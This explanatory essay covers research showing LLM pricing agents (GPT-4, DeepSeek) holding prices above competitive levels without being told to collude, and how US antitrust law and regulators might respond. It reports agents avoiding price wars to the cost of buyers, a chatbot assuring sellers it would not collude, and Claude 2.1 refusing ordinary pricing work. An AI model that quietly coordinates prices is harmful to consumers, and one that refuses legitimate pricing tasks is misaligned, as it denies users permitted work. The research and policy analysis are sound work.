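# What Ran Shorrer's research on collusion by language-model pricing agents means for antitrust law and AI regulation

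## What the experiment found and why the law's demand for an agreement matters

In a simulated market, pricing agents built on a large language model charged prices well above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. US antitrust law punishes agreements to fix prices, and the agents made no agreement that anyone could prosecute.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that responds to written instructions. A pricing agent is software that sets a firm's price. Sellers on Amazon and elsewhere have used pricing software for more than a decade, most of it without an LLM. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used LLMs as pricing agents and studied what happened when two of them competed. Sara Fish and Yannai Gonczarowski work at Harvard, and Ran Shorrer is an economist at Penn State.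 They dated the first version of the paper 31 March 2024 and have revised it repeatedly. The version of 20 August 2026 keeps the original market experiment and adds tests of why the agents price as they do.

The worry is older than LLMs. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues ran pricing agents that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and tracks how much each one earns. They also ended up charging supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the competitive level. Economists call it autonomous algorithmic collusion when AI algorithms produce such prices without anyone having designed or instructed them to. Sceptics answered that Q-learning needs long and costly training, and that a competitor can easily exploit a firm that relies on it. An LLM comes already trained, which removes much of the first difficulty, and Fish and colleagues argue that its ability to cope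 with many kinds of opponent removes the second.

### Two firms and two prompts

The market has two firms that sell similar but not identical products. In each of 300 periods, each firm's agent sends a prompt (written instructions and data) to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which replies with the firm's price for that period. The prompt contains the firm's cost per unit, a price ceiling and a record of the last 100 periods, with both firms' prices but only the firm's own sales and profit. It doesn't include the formula that turns prices into sales. GPT-4 keeps no memory between calls, so the agent also writes down its plans and insights each period, and the next prompt includes them.

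The agents could communicate only through the prices they set. OpenAI did not train its models on the queries, so information could not pass between the agents that way. According to the March 2024 version of the paper, the prompts did not reveal that the competitor was a computer.

Fish and colleagues tried two prompts, P1 and P2. Both ask the agent to set prices that "maximize the user's profit in the long run" and tell it to explore many strategies. P1 then emphasizes profit again, with the instruction "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 invites the agent to try "possibly risky or aggressive options" and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each prompt 21 times, seven at each of three currency scales, because an LLM might treat a price of 1.50 differently from a price of 15.

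Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, measured over the last 50 periods of each run. P1 gave substantially higher prices than P2, sometimes above even the monopoly price, which is the price a single owner of both firms would choose to maximise their joint profit. Profits under P1 came close to the monopoly level. P2 told the agents that a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more. P1 left this out, but when Fish and colleagues asked P1 agents whether it was true, they consistently said yes. The prompts therefore differed in what they emphasised, and a lawyer would read P1, which does not mention a competitor, as an ordinary instruction to make money.

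GPT-4 has long been out of date, but appendices to the August 2026 version of the paper repeat the test with newer models and with different kinds of agents competing against each other.

### What a price cut would earn

The demand formula in the paper makes it possible to work out what each firm stood to gain or lose. The figures that follow are a calculation from that formula, not results of the experiment. Each product has quality 2 and costs 1 to make, the differentiation between products is 0.25 and the scale is 100, which gives firm 1 sales of

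$$q_1 = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

and a profit of $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$. The 1 at the end of the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm.

| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price, about 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both at the monopoly price, about 1.92 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| Firm 1 cuts to 1.60, firm 2 stays at 1.92 | 40.5 | 17.3 |
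| Both at 1.60 | 27.2 | 27.2 |

The competitive price here is the Nash price, at which neither firm can gain by changing only its own price if the two set prices only once. It is above cost because the products differ and some customers will pay a little more for the one they prefer.

Both firms do well at the monopoly price, but each can earn more in the short run by cutting its price. If firm 1 cuts to 1.60, it gains nearly 7 in that period, and firm 2 loses about half its profit. If firm 2 then matches the cut and both stay at 1.60, firm 1 earns about 6.5 less per period than it did at the monopoly price, so two periods of matching wipe out the gain. If prices fall to 1.47, one period is enough. High prices therefore last only if each firm expects the other to respond to a cut, or if neither discovers that a cut is profitable.

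### Why the agents kept prices up

The plans that the agents wrote for themselves offer some evidence about which it was. Fish and colleagues split the plans from all 42 runs into 88,419 sentences and found the phrases "price war" or "pricing war" in only 239. By a standard measure of similarity in meaning, 221 of those were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and P1 agents wrote about 60% of the 221.

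An LLM's account of its own reasons can be a poor guide to what drives its output, so the researchers tested whether such sentences affect prices. They took three from P1 plans, including a warning against drastic price drops. They then rewound each run to an early period (2 to 13), replaced one agent's plans with one of the sentences, erased its insights and let it set the next price. Across 3,024 trials, the price averaged 0.039 higher than in the original run. The August 2026 version gives this as about 5% of the monopoly markup (the gap between the monopoly price and cost), but it is closer to 4% of the 0.92 markup in the worked example.

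The rise was larger for P2 agents (0.058) than for P1 agents (0.020). Fish and colleagues infer that P1 already inclines an agent to avoid price wars, even when its plans do not say so, and that a planted warning therefore changes less. Erasing the insights might itself have moved prices, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because prices fell by 0.038 when the researchers erased the insights in the same way and planted sentences about undercutting the competitor. The planted text does seem to affect the price. However, a rise of 0.039 is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and the monopoly price, and the paper claims only that concern about price wars is part of the explanation.

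The prices are the other source of evidence. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on both firms' prices in the previous period. When the rival's price was 0.10 lower, a P1 agent's next price was on average about 0.01 lower, and a P2 agent's about 0.002 lower. Agents, especially P1 agents, also tended to stay near their own last price, so a response faded over several periods. Fish and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

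It is also consistent with other explanations. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, points out that a firm that follows a rival's price cut may be making the selfish, competitive reply, and that only a punishment that costs the punisher something is strong evidence of an attempt to collude. In the worked market, a seller that considered only the current period would lower its price by about 0.13 when its rival moved from 1.92 to 1.60. The average P1 response to a cut of that size would be about 0.03 in the next period, and about 0.06 if the rival stayed at 1.60. Firm 1 would still earn about 38 a period, more than the 33.75 it gave up. So the measured responses are too weak on their own to explain why undercutting did not pay. The agents may react far more sharply to a deep cut than to the small movements that make up most of the data, or they may have expected a retaliation that would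 never have come. The planted sentences fit the second possibility better than any of the price data do.

### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts have interpreted all three terms as requiring an agreement among competitors to limit competition. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) collects the Supreme Court's definitions of such an agreement, which include "a meeting of minds" (1946) and "a conscious commitment to a common scheme" (1984). In practice, plaintiffs need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently, and those who succeed have almost always shown an overt act of communication.

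Using software does not prevent such a case if people agreed first. Fisher (2025), in *Tacit Agreements to Collude*, cites *United States v. Topkins*, in which a man who sold posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to fixing prices with his competitors after writing computer code to carry out their agreement. The crime would have been the same if he had used a telephone. The suits over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, at least involve a common supplier through which the landlords might have agreed. The GPT-4 experiment involved no prior agreement and no intermediary to arrange one.

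The agents' behavior looks more like tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high by watching and responding to each other's prices without an agreement. Tacit collusion is lawful. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, gave the best-known statement of this point when he wrote that Section 1 "does not require sellers to compete" and "just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete". Fish and colleagues quoted the remark on the slides of a 2025 talk without naming the case, which Harrington identifies as *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, decided by the Seventh Circuit in December 2010.

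That lawsuit was decided on this distinction. Customers accused the four big US mobile carriers of conspiring to raise the price of a single text message, which rose from about 5 cents or less in 2005 to 20 cents in 2008 while costs were falling. The 2010 ruling that contains Posner's remark let the suit go ahead because the complaint alleged not only parallel prices but also that the carriers had exchanged price information at trade association meetings and changed their pricing structures all at once. The best evidence the customers found in three years of discovery was an email in which a T-Mobile employee called the company's latest price increase "colusive". Posner (2015), in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, was not persuaded by it and upheld the judgment for the carriers: "Express collusion violates antitrust law; tacit collusion does not."

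His reasons are practical. In a market with few sellers and a uniform product, prices may settle at the level that maximises joint profit without anyone agreeing to it. If that were illegal, a seller might have to prove that its price only covered its costs plus a reasonable return, and the courts would then be regulating prices as if every such firm were a public utility. A newcomer that charged the going rate would be a tacit colluder too, so the rule could deter entrants who might bring prices down. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, had made a similar argument in a 1988 appeals case that Dorner quotes. Breyer wrote that such pricing is not desirable, but that courts allow it because it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy", since no one can sensibly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024)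 adds that tacit collusion is hard to prove because it is hard to tell apart from independent decisions that merely take rivals into account.

These reasons don't change the harm to buyers. If the price is 1.92 instead of 1.47, they pay the same extra whether two managers agreed on it or two programs reached it on their own. In the worked example, the higher price costs buyers about 38 per period, by the usual measure of consumer surplus for this kind of demand, and brings the two firms about 23 between them. The difference is a net loss, because some customers stop buying. This is why a number of scholars have never been satisfied with the law's requirement of an agreement. In his 2015 opinion, Posner disagrees with Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School, who argues that tacit collusion should count as a violation. Posner himself had once leaned toward that view. Keith Hylton of Boston University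 recounts that in 1969 Posner called for more aggressive use of Section 1 where the evidence of conspiracy is circumstantial.

The practical reasons for tolerating tacit collusion also assume human sellers. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that these assumptions do not hold for algorithms, and that existing antitrust law can therefore reach tacit collusion between them. Breyer's question, at least, changes when the seller is a program. A manager who reads the same websites as everyone else could not realistically obey an order to disregard competitors, but a court could check what data go into a prompt. Arunachaleswaran, Collina, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, consider a roughly similar rule as a first attempt. It would permit algorithms that set prices without regard to competitors' prices, on the ground that an algorithm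 that cannot react cannot threaten. But they do not think that removing threats is enough to keep prices down.

### What "collusion" means in the paper

Much of the disagreement over the experiment comes from the word "collusion" in the paper's title. The August 2026 version deliberately uses "algorithmic collusion" in a broad economic sense, and the slides for the talk *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski, 2025) explain it as prices above the Nash level. By that standard, agents with either prompt colluded.

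Many economists require more than supracompetitive prices before they call something collusion. Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting. He does not equate it with supracompetitive prices because a government price floor would also produce them. The planted sentences and the partial matching of rivals' prices are evidence of collusion in this narrower sense, though weaker evidence than the high prices are of collusion in the broad sense.

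Harrington's definition is close to the language of the courts. Firms will adopt such a strategy only if each believes that the others have adopted it, and he notes that this amounts to a common scheme and even a meeting of minds. But courts also look at how the firms reached that understanding, and they condemn it when the firms did so by communicating. A judge can therefore accept every fact in an economist's report that finds collusion and still rule for the firms.

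The gap is even wider with LLM agents, because the managers need not have reached any understanding. Fish and colleagues describe merchants who each hand their pricing to an LLM in good faith, with no wish to charge more than a competitive price. A prosecutor who seized every file from the 42 runs would find an instruction to maximise profit and thousands of lines of plans, some about avoiding a price war. Each agent wrote its plans for its own later use and never sent them to the other side. Harrington, writing before anyone had tried this with an LLM, concluded that such collusion by autonomous software is lawful under existing case law.

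## The view that existing law is enough, and the RealPage cases

Harrington's conclusion concerns software that reaches high prices by itself. The best-known US lawsuits over pricing software instead involve competitors that buy price recommendations from the same supplier and give it confidential data to work with. The officials who enforce Section 1 believe that it already covers this arrangement and would still cover it if the supplier's software were an LLM. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, made their case in *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech he gave in San Francisco on 14 May 2026.

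Glad starts from the rule that competitors must set their prices independently, which applies whether they give up that independence in a hotel suite, in a text thread or through a shared algorithm. An executive cannot escape liability by showing that a program chose the price. Glad locates intent in "the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system", so intent depends on what people knew about the system when they used it. A prosecutor must prove that defendants acted intentionally, but not that they knew they were committing a crime.

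Glad also expects software to make cartels easier to detect. Each query to an LLM leaves a log, and each change of settings leaves a timestamp. Only a handful of executives might know about a traditional cartel, and they have good reason to keep quiet, while engineers, data scientists and sales staff all know how a pricing product works. Any of them can now earn a reward for reporting collusion. The department paid its first reward, $1 million, in January 2026 to someone who had exposed bid rigging in online used-car auctions.

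This argument is strong for arrangements that somebody made, but weaker for the GPT-4 experiment, which left a complete log but no secret for an insider to report. The criminal side of the argument also rests on law that no court has tested on pricing algorithms, as the law firm A&O Shearman points out in *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools*. The case against the Amazon poster seller ended in a plea deal, and the Justice Department explored criminal charges over rental software before it chose civil ones.

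### How RealPage set rents

That civil case is the enforcers' main example. RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest US supplier of software that recommends apartment rents. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a court filing that explains the settlement to the public, describes how the software worked.

RealPage drew nonpublic data from the programs landlords use for their accounts and leases, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. It used the pooled data to train models that predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment, or an existing tenant to renew. When run for a particular building, the software combined such predictions with confidential data from competing buildings and recommended a rent for each floor plan. Landlords could set the software to accept its recommendations automatically.

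Rules called guardrails could override the models. RealPage calculated a price floor and a price ceiling for each property from competitors' data. According to the complaint, the software did not recommend rents below the floor but sometimes recommended rents above the ceiling. Such a rule pushes rents up even if the model is unbiased, because it removes unusually low recommendations and keeps some unusually high ones.

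The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that landlords violated Section 1 by agreeing to share sensitive information for use in each other's pricing, and by agreeing to use software that they knew was designed to align their rents. The complaint also described meetings at which competing landlords discussed pricing strategies. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the state's biggest metropolitan areas, WSOC-TV in Charlotte reported.

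Every landlord had signed a licence with RealPage, and the government treated those licences, and the data shared under them, as the agreements. Unlike the text-messaging customers, it therefore did not have to search for an agreement. A seller that subscribes to an LLM also signs a contract, but that contract need not give the seller's competitors anything.

### What the settlement changed

The department filed its settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025. Under the main term, RealPage may use only the landlord's own data and public information when its software produces a price (which the department calls "runtime operation"), with narrow exceptions. One exception lets a landlord with too little history use data from a building in a different metropolitan area.

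The rules for training are looser. RealPage may train its models on landlords' confidential data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force, although it must leave out most information on rents. The age limit works because most US leases last a year, and only about 7% run longer. The three existing models may not distinguish between areas within a state, and future models may not distinguish between areas within the country. In his speech, Glad describes the state-level limit as a restriction on what RealPage may report to landlords, but the department's filing applies it to model training.

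RealPage also had to make its guardrails symmetrical, so that recommended rents can fall below the floor by the same percentage as they can rise above the ceiling. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend the term by up to 18 months. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The judgment lasts seven years, though the Justice Department can end it after four. Five of the six landlords have also settled with the department, most recently Pinnacle on 4 September 2026. The sixth, Camden Property Trust, had not settled by then, according to the trade publication Multifamily Dive. Some states are still pursuing RealPage and are trying to stop the company from using the federal deal to end their claims, according to Law360's *States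 Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

Renters brought their own class actions against RealPage and about 50 apartment owners and managers. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Supporters of existing law can fairly cite these results, because that law changed the product and produced a large payment without any new federal statute. But settlements create no precedent, and because so many defendants settled, the RealPage litigation has given other courts little guidance on what the law prohibits.

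### The missing rim

Other cases have come closer to drawing that line. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors conspire through a common partner. The partner is the hub, its dealings with each competitor are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors themselves is the rim.

The rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves, determines how a court judges the arrangement. If there is a rim, the competitors have fixed prices together, and courts apply the per se rule, under which the agreement is illegal without any study of its effects on the market. The per se rule also allows criminal charges, which is why Glad calls the rim "the hinge" of these cases. If there are only separate contracts between a supplier and its customers, courts assess them under the rule of reason, which weighs harms against benefits.

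In December 2024 a federal court in Seattle let *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, a suit over algorithmic price fixing, go forward and held that the allegations could amount to a per se violation. Courts dismissed two suits over hotel software made by Cendyn. In one of them, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, guests of Las Vegas hotels argued first that the hotels had conspired with each other, and later that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn restrained trade even without a conspiracy. The trial court in Nevada rejected both theories, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal on 15 August 2025. It held that a firm does not restrain trade merely by subscribing independently to a pricing algorithm, even if it knows that its competitors use the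 same one, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies (Somewhat) the Antitrust Risk of Pricing Algorithms* (2025).

The other hotel suit, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, concerned casino hotels in Atlantic City. A trial court in New Jersey dismissed it in 2024, and Glad counted it among the defendants' victories in the speech. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on 29 July 2026, eleven weeks after the speech. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) identifies the Third Circuit as the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price fixing survive a motion to dismiss.

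The two New Jersey rulings depend on different readings of the same complaint. The trial judge found no allegation that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, but the appeals court read the complaint to allege that the software processed each hotel's non-public data "along with" similar data from competitors, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The plaintiffs also alleged that the hotels followed the software's recommendations about 90% of the time, according to the payments news site PYMNTS.

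The conflict between the Third and Ninth Circuits is narrower than Arnold & Porter suggests in describing the Third as breaking with the Ninth. The Ninth Circuit's main holding was about independent subscriptions to the software. The Third Circuit's decision, *Cornish-Adebiyi*, is the first from an appeals court to deal squarely with what a plaintiff must allege to show a hub-and-spoke conspiracy through an algorithm, as Paul, Weiss notes in *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*. Both rulings can be right if using the same software is lawful but pooling confidential data through it, and then following the result, is evidence of an agreement. The Third Circuit also decided only that the case may continue, so the plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations.

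### Do two firms with the same LLM share a hub?

Later in the speech, Glad raises three questions about LLMs but says he is not announcing a theory under which the department would bring charges. He first asks what the agreement would be. In his example, two competitors adopt the same model, each feeds it confidential data on prices or capacity, and both follow its recommendations. He says the antitrust analysis begins if each firm understood that its data would shape the other's recommendations.

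The firms in the GPT-4 experiment took the first and last of those steps, since both used the same model and charged what it recommended. But neither gave the model information that could reach the other firm. Each prompt combined the firm's own figures with prices both firms could see, which the RealPage judgment allows. Neither firm would have to change its prompt to comply with the judgment's limits on runtime data.

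OpenAI is a hub only in the sense that it supplies both firms. It gives them a common way of thinking about prices, perhaps including the reluctance to start a price war that Fish and colleagues found in the agents' plans. That could matter a great deal to buyers, but legally it resembles two shops hiring managers who attended the same business school. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would protect the firms even if each knew what the other was using, and the Third Circuit's would not obviously help a plaintiff, because no confidential data are pooled. The answer would change if the two firms had agreed with each other to use GPT-4, because that agreement would form the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

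One of the landlord settlements goes further than the RealPage judgment. Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, may not use an outside pricing product trained on data other than its own, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). Taken literally, this term would rule out any general-purpose LLM. The department more likely meant rival landlords' records, and the term binds only one company, but it shows that the wording of a rule about training could greatly change what the rule covers.

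Glad thinks training might also make an LLM a hub. He observes that most AI providers train their models on users' inputs by default and disclose this in their terms of service. If competitors know this and enter confidential data, information could pass between them through the model. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI did not train on the queries, so this channel was closed, but prices rose anyway. A company that opts out of training therefore removes Glad's best argument against it, but its customers may not pay any less, because prices can rise without the channel.

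Where companies do allow training, the theory is still hard to prove. A firm can learn from the terms of service what may happen to its own data, but not which model its competitor uses. RealPage's software could use rivals' data whenever it priced an apartment, whereas an LLM would take in a rival's figures only in a later round of training, mixed with an enormous amount of other text. It is unclear whether a pricing agent could then recover anything useful. The department's own settlement allows some training on competitors' data once the data are old enough.

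Glad's second question is where intent lies when a manager prompts a model and the model devises the pricing rule. He answers that it lies in what the manager knew and did. That works well against someone who uses an AI agent to contact a competitor, and it has some force against a manager who has read about the experiment and picks GPT-4 because it tends to keep prices high. But Section 1 requires an agreement as well as intent, so a firm that wants high prices and acts alone has not broken it.

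The third question is whether the per se rule applies. Glad says that it does where competitors have agreed to stop competing, whether "through architecture, through information sharing, or through follow-the-algorithm understandings". This requires an agreement, so two firms whose pricing runs on one model would not be covered on that basis alone, even under "architecture", the broadest of these terms. The department took a similar position in March 2025 in a case about the health-cost company MultiPlan, telling the court that the per se rule can cover "competitors' joint use of a common pricing algorithm", according to Mondaq's *Collusion by Code*. It is hard to describe two firms that separately subscribe to an LLM as using it jointly.

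Glad's position therefore works well for software like RealPage's but leaves the conduct in the experiment outside the law. Sethi argues that existing law can reach tacit collusion between algorithms, which would cover that conduct. But courts would have to abandon the distinction between agreement and tacit collusion, which Glad accepts when he says that Section 1 requires a meeting of minds. A defender of Glad's view could reply, more practically, that many firms may buy LLM pricing as a finished product from a specialist vendor. If the vendor improves the product by pooling its clients' data, the RealPage cases become directly relevant. How much of the problem existing law can handle then depends on how companies use LLMs.

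### California and New York

Some states and cities have legislated without waiting for the courts. The governors of California and New York signed laws on pricing software in October 2025, and cities including Philadelphia and Seattle have passed ordinances against rent-setting software (Fortune, 2025).

New York's law applies only to residential rents. It covers software that collects information such as rents or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other lease terms. If a landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on those recommendations, the law treats this as an unlawful agreement, so a plaintiff does not have to prove that the landlords made a separate promise to each other. Two landlords who each gave an LLM only their own records would probably fall outside the law, because the software would not be combining information from both. An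 LLM that looked up both landlords' advertised rents would be a harder case.

California's law, AB 325, covers all products. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, including software, that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence a price. The data need not be confidential. GPT-4 as used in the experiment seems to fit this definition, since both firms used it and each firm's prompt included the other's prices.

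A firm can use a common pricing algorithm without breaking the law, however. AB 325 prohibits using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or using one while coercing someone else to adopt its recommendations. Two firms that separately chose GPT-4 did neither. The law does make it easier to start a lawsuit, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. A customer who sued the two firms in California might therefore get far enough in the case to read the agents' plans, but would still have to prove that the firms had an agreement, which they did not.

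## The view that new rules are needed, and what the authors ask of regulators

Fish and colleagues base their case for concern on sellers who do nothing wrong. The March 2024 version of the paper describes several merchants who each tell an LLM about their market and instruct it to focus on long-term revenue. None of them hints at collusion or has any reason to expect it. Some, as a precaution, ask the LLM whether it might collude, and it says it won't. They then let it set their prices, and buyers pay more, even though the authors write that there "would be no red flags whatsoever."

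In March 2024 the authors asked the paid version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4 Turbo, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers or form a cartel. It answered no, and added that such practices are illegal in many places. A lawyer could defend that answer because the agents in the experiment made no agreement. It was wrong only if "collude" has the economist's broad meaning. The answer also came from a different version of GPT-4 than the one that set prices in the experiment, and it shows little beyond how an LLM has learned to answer questions about cartels.

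A prosecutor would struggle to charge such a merchant. Section 1 requires an agreement, and none of the merchants has dealt with another, either directly or through a supplier that pools their data. Intent is also missing, because Glad looks for it in what the manager knew and did. This manager asked about the risk and got a reassuring answer, so the chat log would help the defence. Fish and colleagues quote a 2020 policy paper by the economist Timo Klein, who expected such collusion to be "very difficult to prosecute" because firms may not know what strategy their software has learned. Intent may become easier to prove as warnings about LLM pricing spread, but prosecutors would still have to show an agreement.

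### From a call for regulation to a set of questions

In the abstract of the March 2024 version, Fish and colleagues wrote that their findings "underscore the need for antitrust regulation regarding algorithmic pricing". They ended the paper by asking what the best practices for LLM pricing are, whether certain terms or phrases in prompts should be "mandated or forbidden", and how firms should monitor the "strategic intentions" of their pricing algorithms. By the version of 22 May 2025, they wrote instead that their findings "uncover unique challenges to any future regulation" of LLM pricing agents. That wording implies that rules would be hard to write and leaves open whether they should be written. The August 2026 version, which also quotes Glad's speech, closes with questions about best practice, monitoring and policy, but the paper proposes no rule.

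They took a wider view in *Navigating the Space Between Collision and Collusion*, a June 2025 article for the TechREG Chronicle, a periodical on technology regulation. They expect that AI agents will increasingly have to deal with each other. Agents that work together need to coordinate, they note, but coordination does harm in some settings. A general ban on coordination between agents would therefore be a poor way to stop them from raising prices.

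### Rules about wording

Experiments can help to answer the question about mandatory phrases. Suppose a regulator required every pricing prompt to use the wording of P2, which includes the reminder that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. GPT-4 agents with P2 charged an average of 1.689 over the last 50 periods, almost halfway from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92. The rule would make prices lower than they are under P1, but still well above the competitive level. A seller that complied would at least not be at a disadvantage, since when Fish and colleagues set a P1 agent against a P2 agent, the P2 agent charged less and earned more.

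The best evidence for rules on prompt wording comes from auctions, where changing a single sentence of the prompt all but removed the collusion. The researchers had pairs of agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount to both, with the higher bidder winning and paying its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the item's full value. When agents were told that lower bids mean lower payments, they often bid well below that value and earned 11.5% of it on average. When they were told instead that higher bids are more likely to win, they bid roughly the full value and earned 0.6%.

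A regulator would still need to know which sentence suits each market and each model. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese LLM that is much cheaper to run than GPT-4. P1 again produced higher prices than P2. But in the seven P2 runs used as a baseline for later tests, the average price was 1.398, which is below the competitive level. With the same wording, GPT-4's prices were almost halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Regulators would therefore have to retest any list of approved phrases with every new model.

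Wording can also have unintended effects. Joseph Harrington suggested telling agents to care less about the future. In theory, this gives a firm less reason to fear retaliation and more reason to cut its price now, and people in laboratory experiments have behaved that way. In spring 2025 Fish and colleagues therefore rewrote P2 to say that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later" and ran it 12 times. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the original P2. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars as before, and 91 of the 94 sentences that mentioned them were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future, even one that plays down its importance, made the LLM focus on it, much as people who try not to think of something end up thinking of it.

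The instruction does not specify how strongly to prefer earlier profit, which makes the price result less surprising. In the market worked out earlier, if firm 1 cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.60 and firm 2 permanently matches the cut, firm 1 benefits only if it values profit in the next period no more than about half as much as profit in this one. An agent could therefore follow the instruction and still have good reason to keep its price up. A much stronger instruction might work, but few businesses would want their prices set by an agent that gave so little weight to the next period's profit.

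LLM developers could instead train their models to refuse. In a preliminary test, Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, refused to continue within six periods in two of three runs. In one refusal it wrote that its advice could "manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers". But the test had only one seller, so collusion was impossible, and a refusal this broad would also block ordinary pricing.

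Regulators would also have to decide whom a rule on wording should bind, because merchants do not always write their own prompts. OpenAI opened a store for customised versions of ChatGPT in January 2024, and Fish and colleagues found that it already offered several pricing assistants. Competing sellers could end up using identical instructions that a stranger wrote and none of them has read.

### A warning, a penalty and a third seller

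Garra then tested three remedies on the DeepSeek agents. The first was a warning in the prompt that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and may penalise sustained supracompetitive pricing. The second reduced the profit figures that the agents saw, without telling them why. The third added a seller that picked a random price close to the competitive level each period.

| Condition | Average price, P1 | Average price, P2 | P1 runs above competitive price | P2 runs above competitive price |
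|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.730 | 1.398 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 1.453 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Reduced profits | 1.508 | 1.432 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | 1.290 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The competitive price is 1.473 in the first three rows and 1.389 in the last, because a third seller adds competition.

The warning lowered the average P1 price by about 0.15, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive level. The average P2 price rose slightly. That may be chance with so few runs, but it is no evidence that a warning helps where the prompt already favours competition. Garra also reports that the warning reduced talk of price wars from 1,610 sentences to 503, but these totals seem to come from 42 and 14 runs respectively, so the rate per run hardly changed.

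The reduced profits follow a model that Harrington published in 2005 of how a cartel sets prices when it may have to pay damages. In each period $t$, the agent sees a profit of

$$\tilde{\pi}_t = \pi_t - \phi_t X_t, \qquad X_t = 0.9\,X_{t-1} + 0.15\,\max(0,\; p_t - p^N)\,q_t$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the firm's actual profit, $p_t$ its price, $q_t$ its sales and $p^N$ the competitive price. $X_t$ is a running total of past overcharges that fades over time, and $\phi_t$ is the probability that the regulator detects them. That probability depends mainly on how far average prices over the last 25 periods exceed the competitive level, and it reaches 0.66 if both firms stay at the monopoly price. By these formulas, each firm would then see a profit of about 17 per period instead of 33.75, which is less than the 22.3 it would see at the competitive price.

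This works in a simulation because Garra knows the competitive price. A real regulator would have to estimate it from each firm's costs and customers, which would come close to the price regulation that Posner wanted to keep out of the courts. The law also awards no damages without an agreement, so for the merchants acting in good faith, the scheme would amount to a new tax on high prices. The agents also saw the deduction immediately, whereas firms usually pay antitrust damages years after the overcharge.

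Adding a third seller had the largest effect, though any new competitor would have caused part of the fall. A regulator cannot simply create a new competitor, and Garra accepts that this remedy is hard to justify as light regulation. The nearest practical equivalents are long-standing measures such as blocking mergers and removing barriers to entry.

### Harrington's ban on collusive algorithms

Harrington made a more ambitious proposal, to prohibit certain pricing algorithms outright, in the same article where he concluded that collusion by autonomous software is lawful. Courts look for communication between managers because they cannot observe the strategy in a manager's head. But they can inspect or test a program, so the law could prohibit the strategy itself when it rewards rivals for high prices and punishes them for price cuts. Harrington wants researchers to identify which properties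 to ban by letting learning algorithms compete in simulated markets and comparing those that reach high prices with those that don't. They would then check whether banning the properties that set the first group apart would also harm legitimate pricing.

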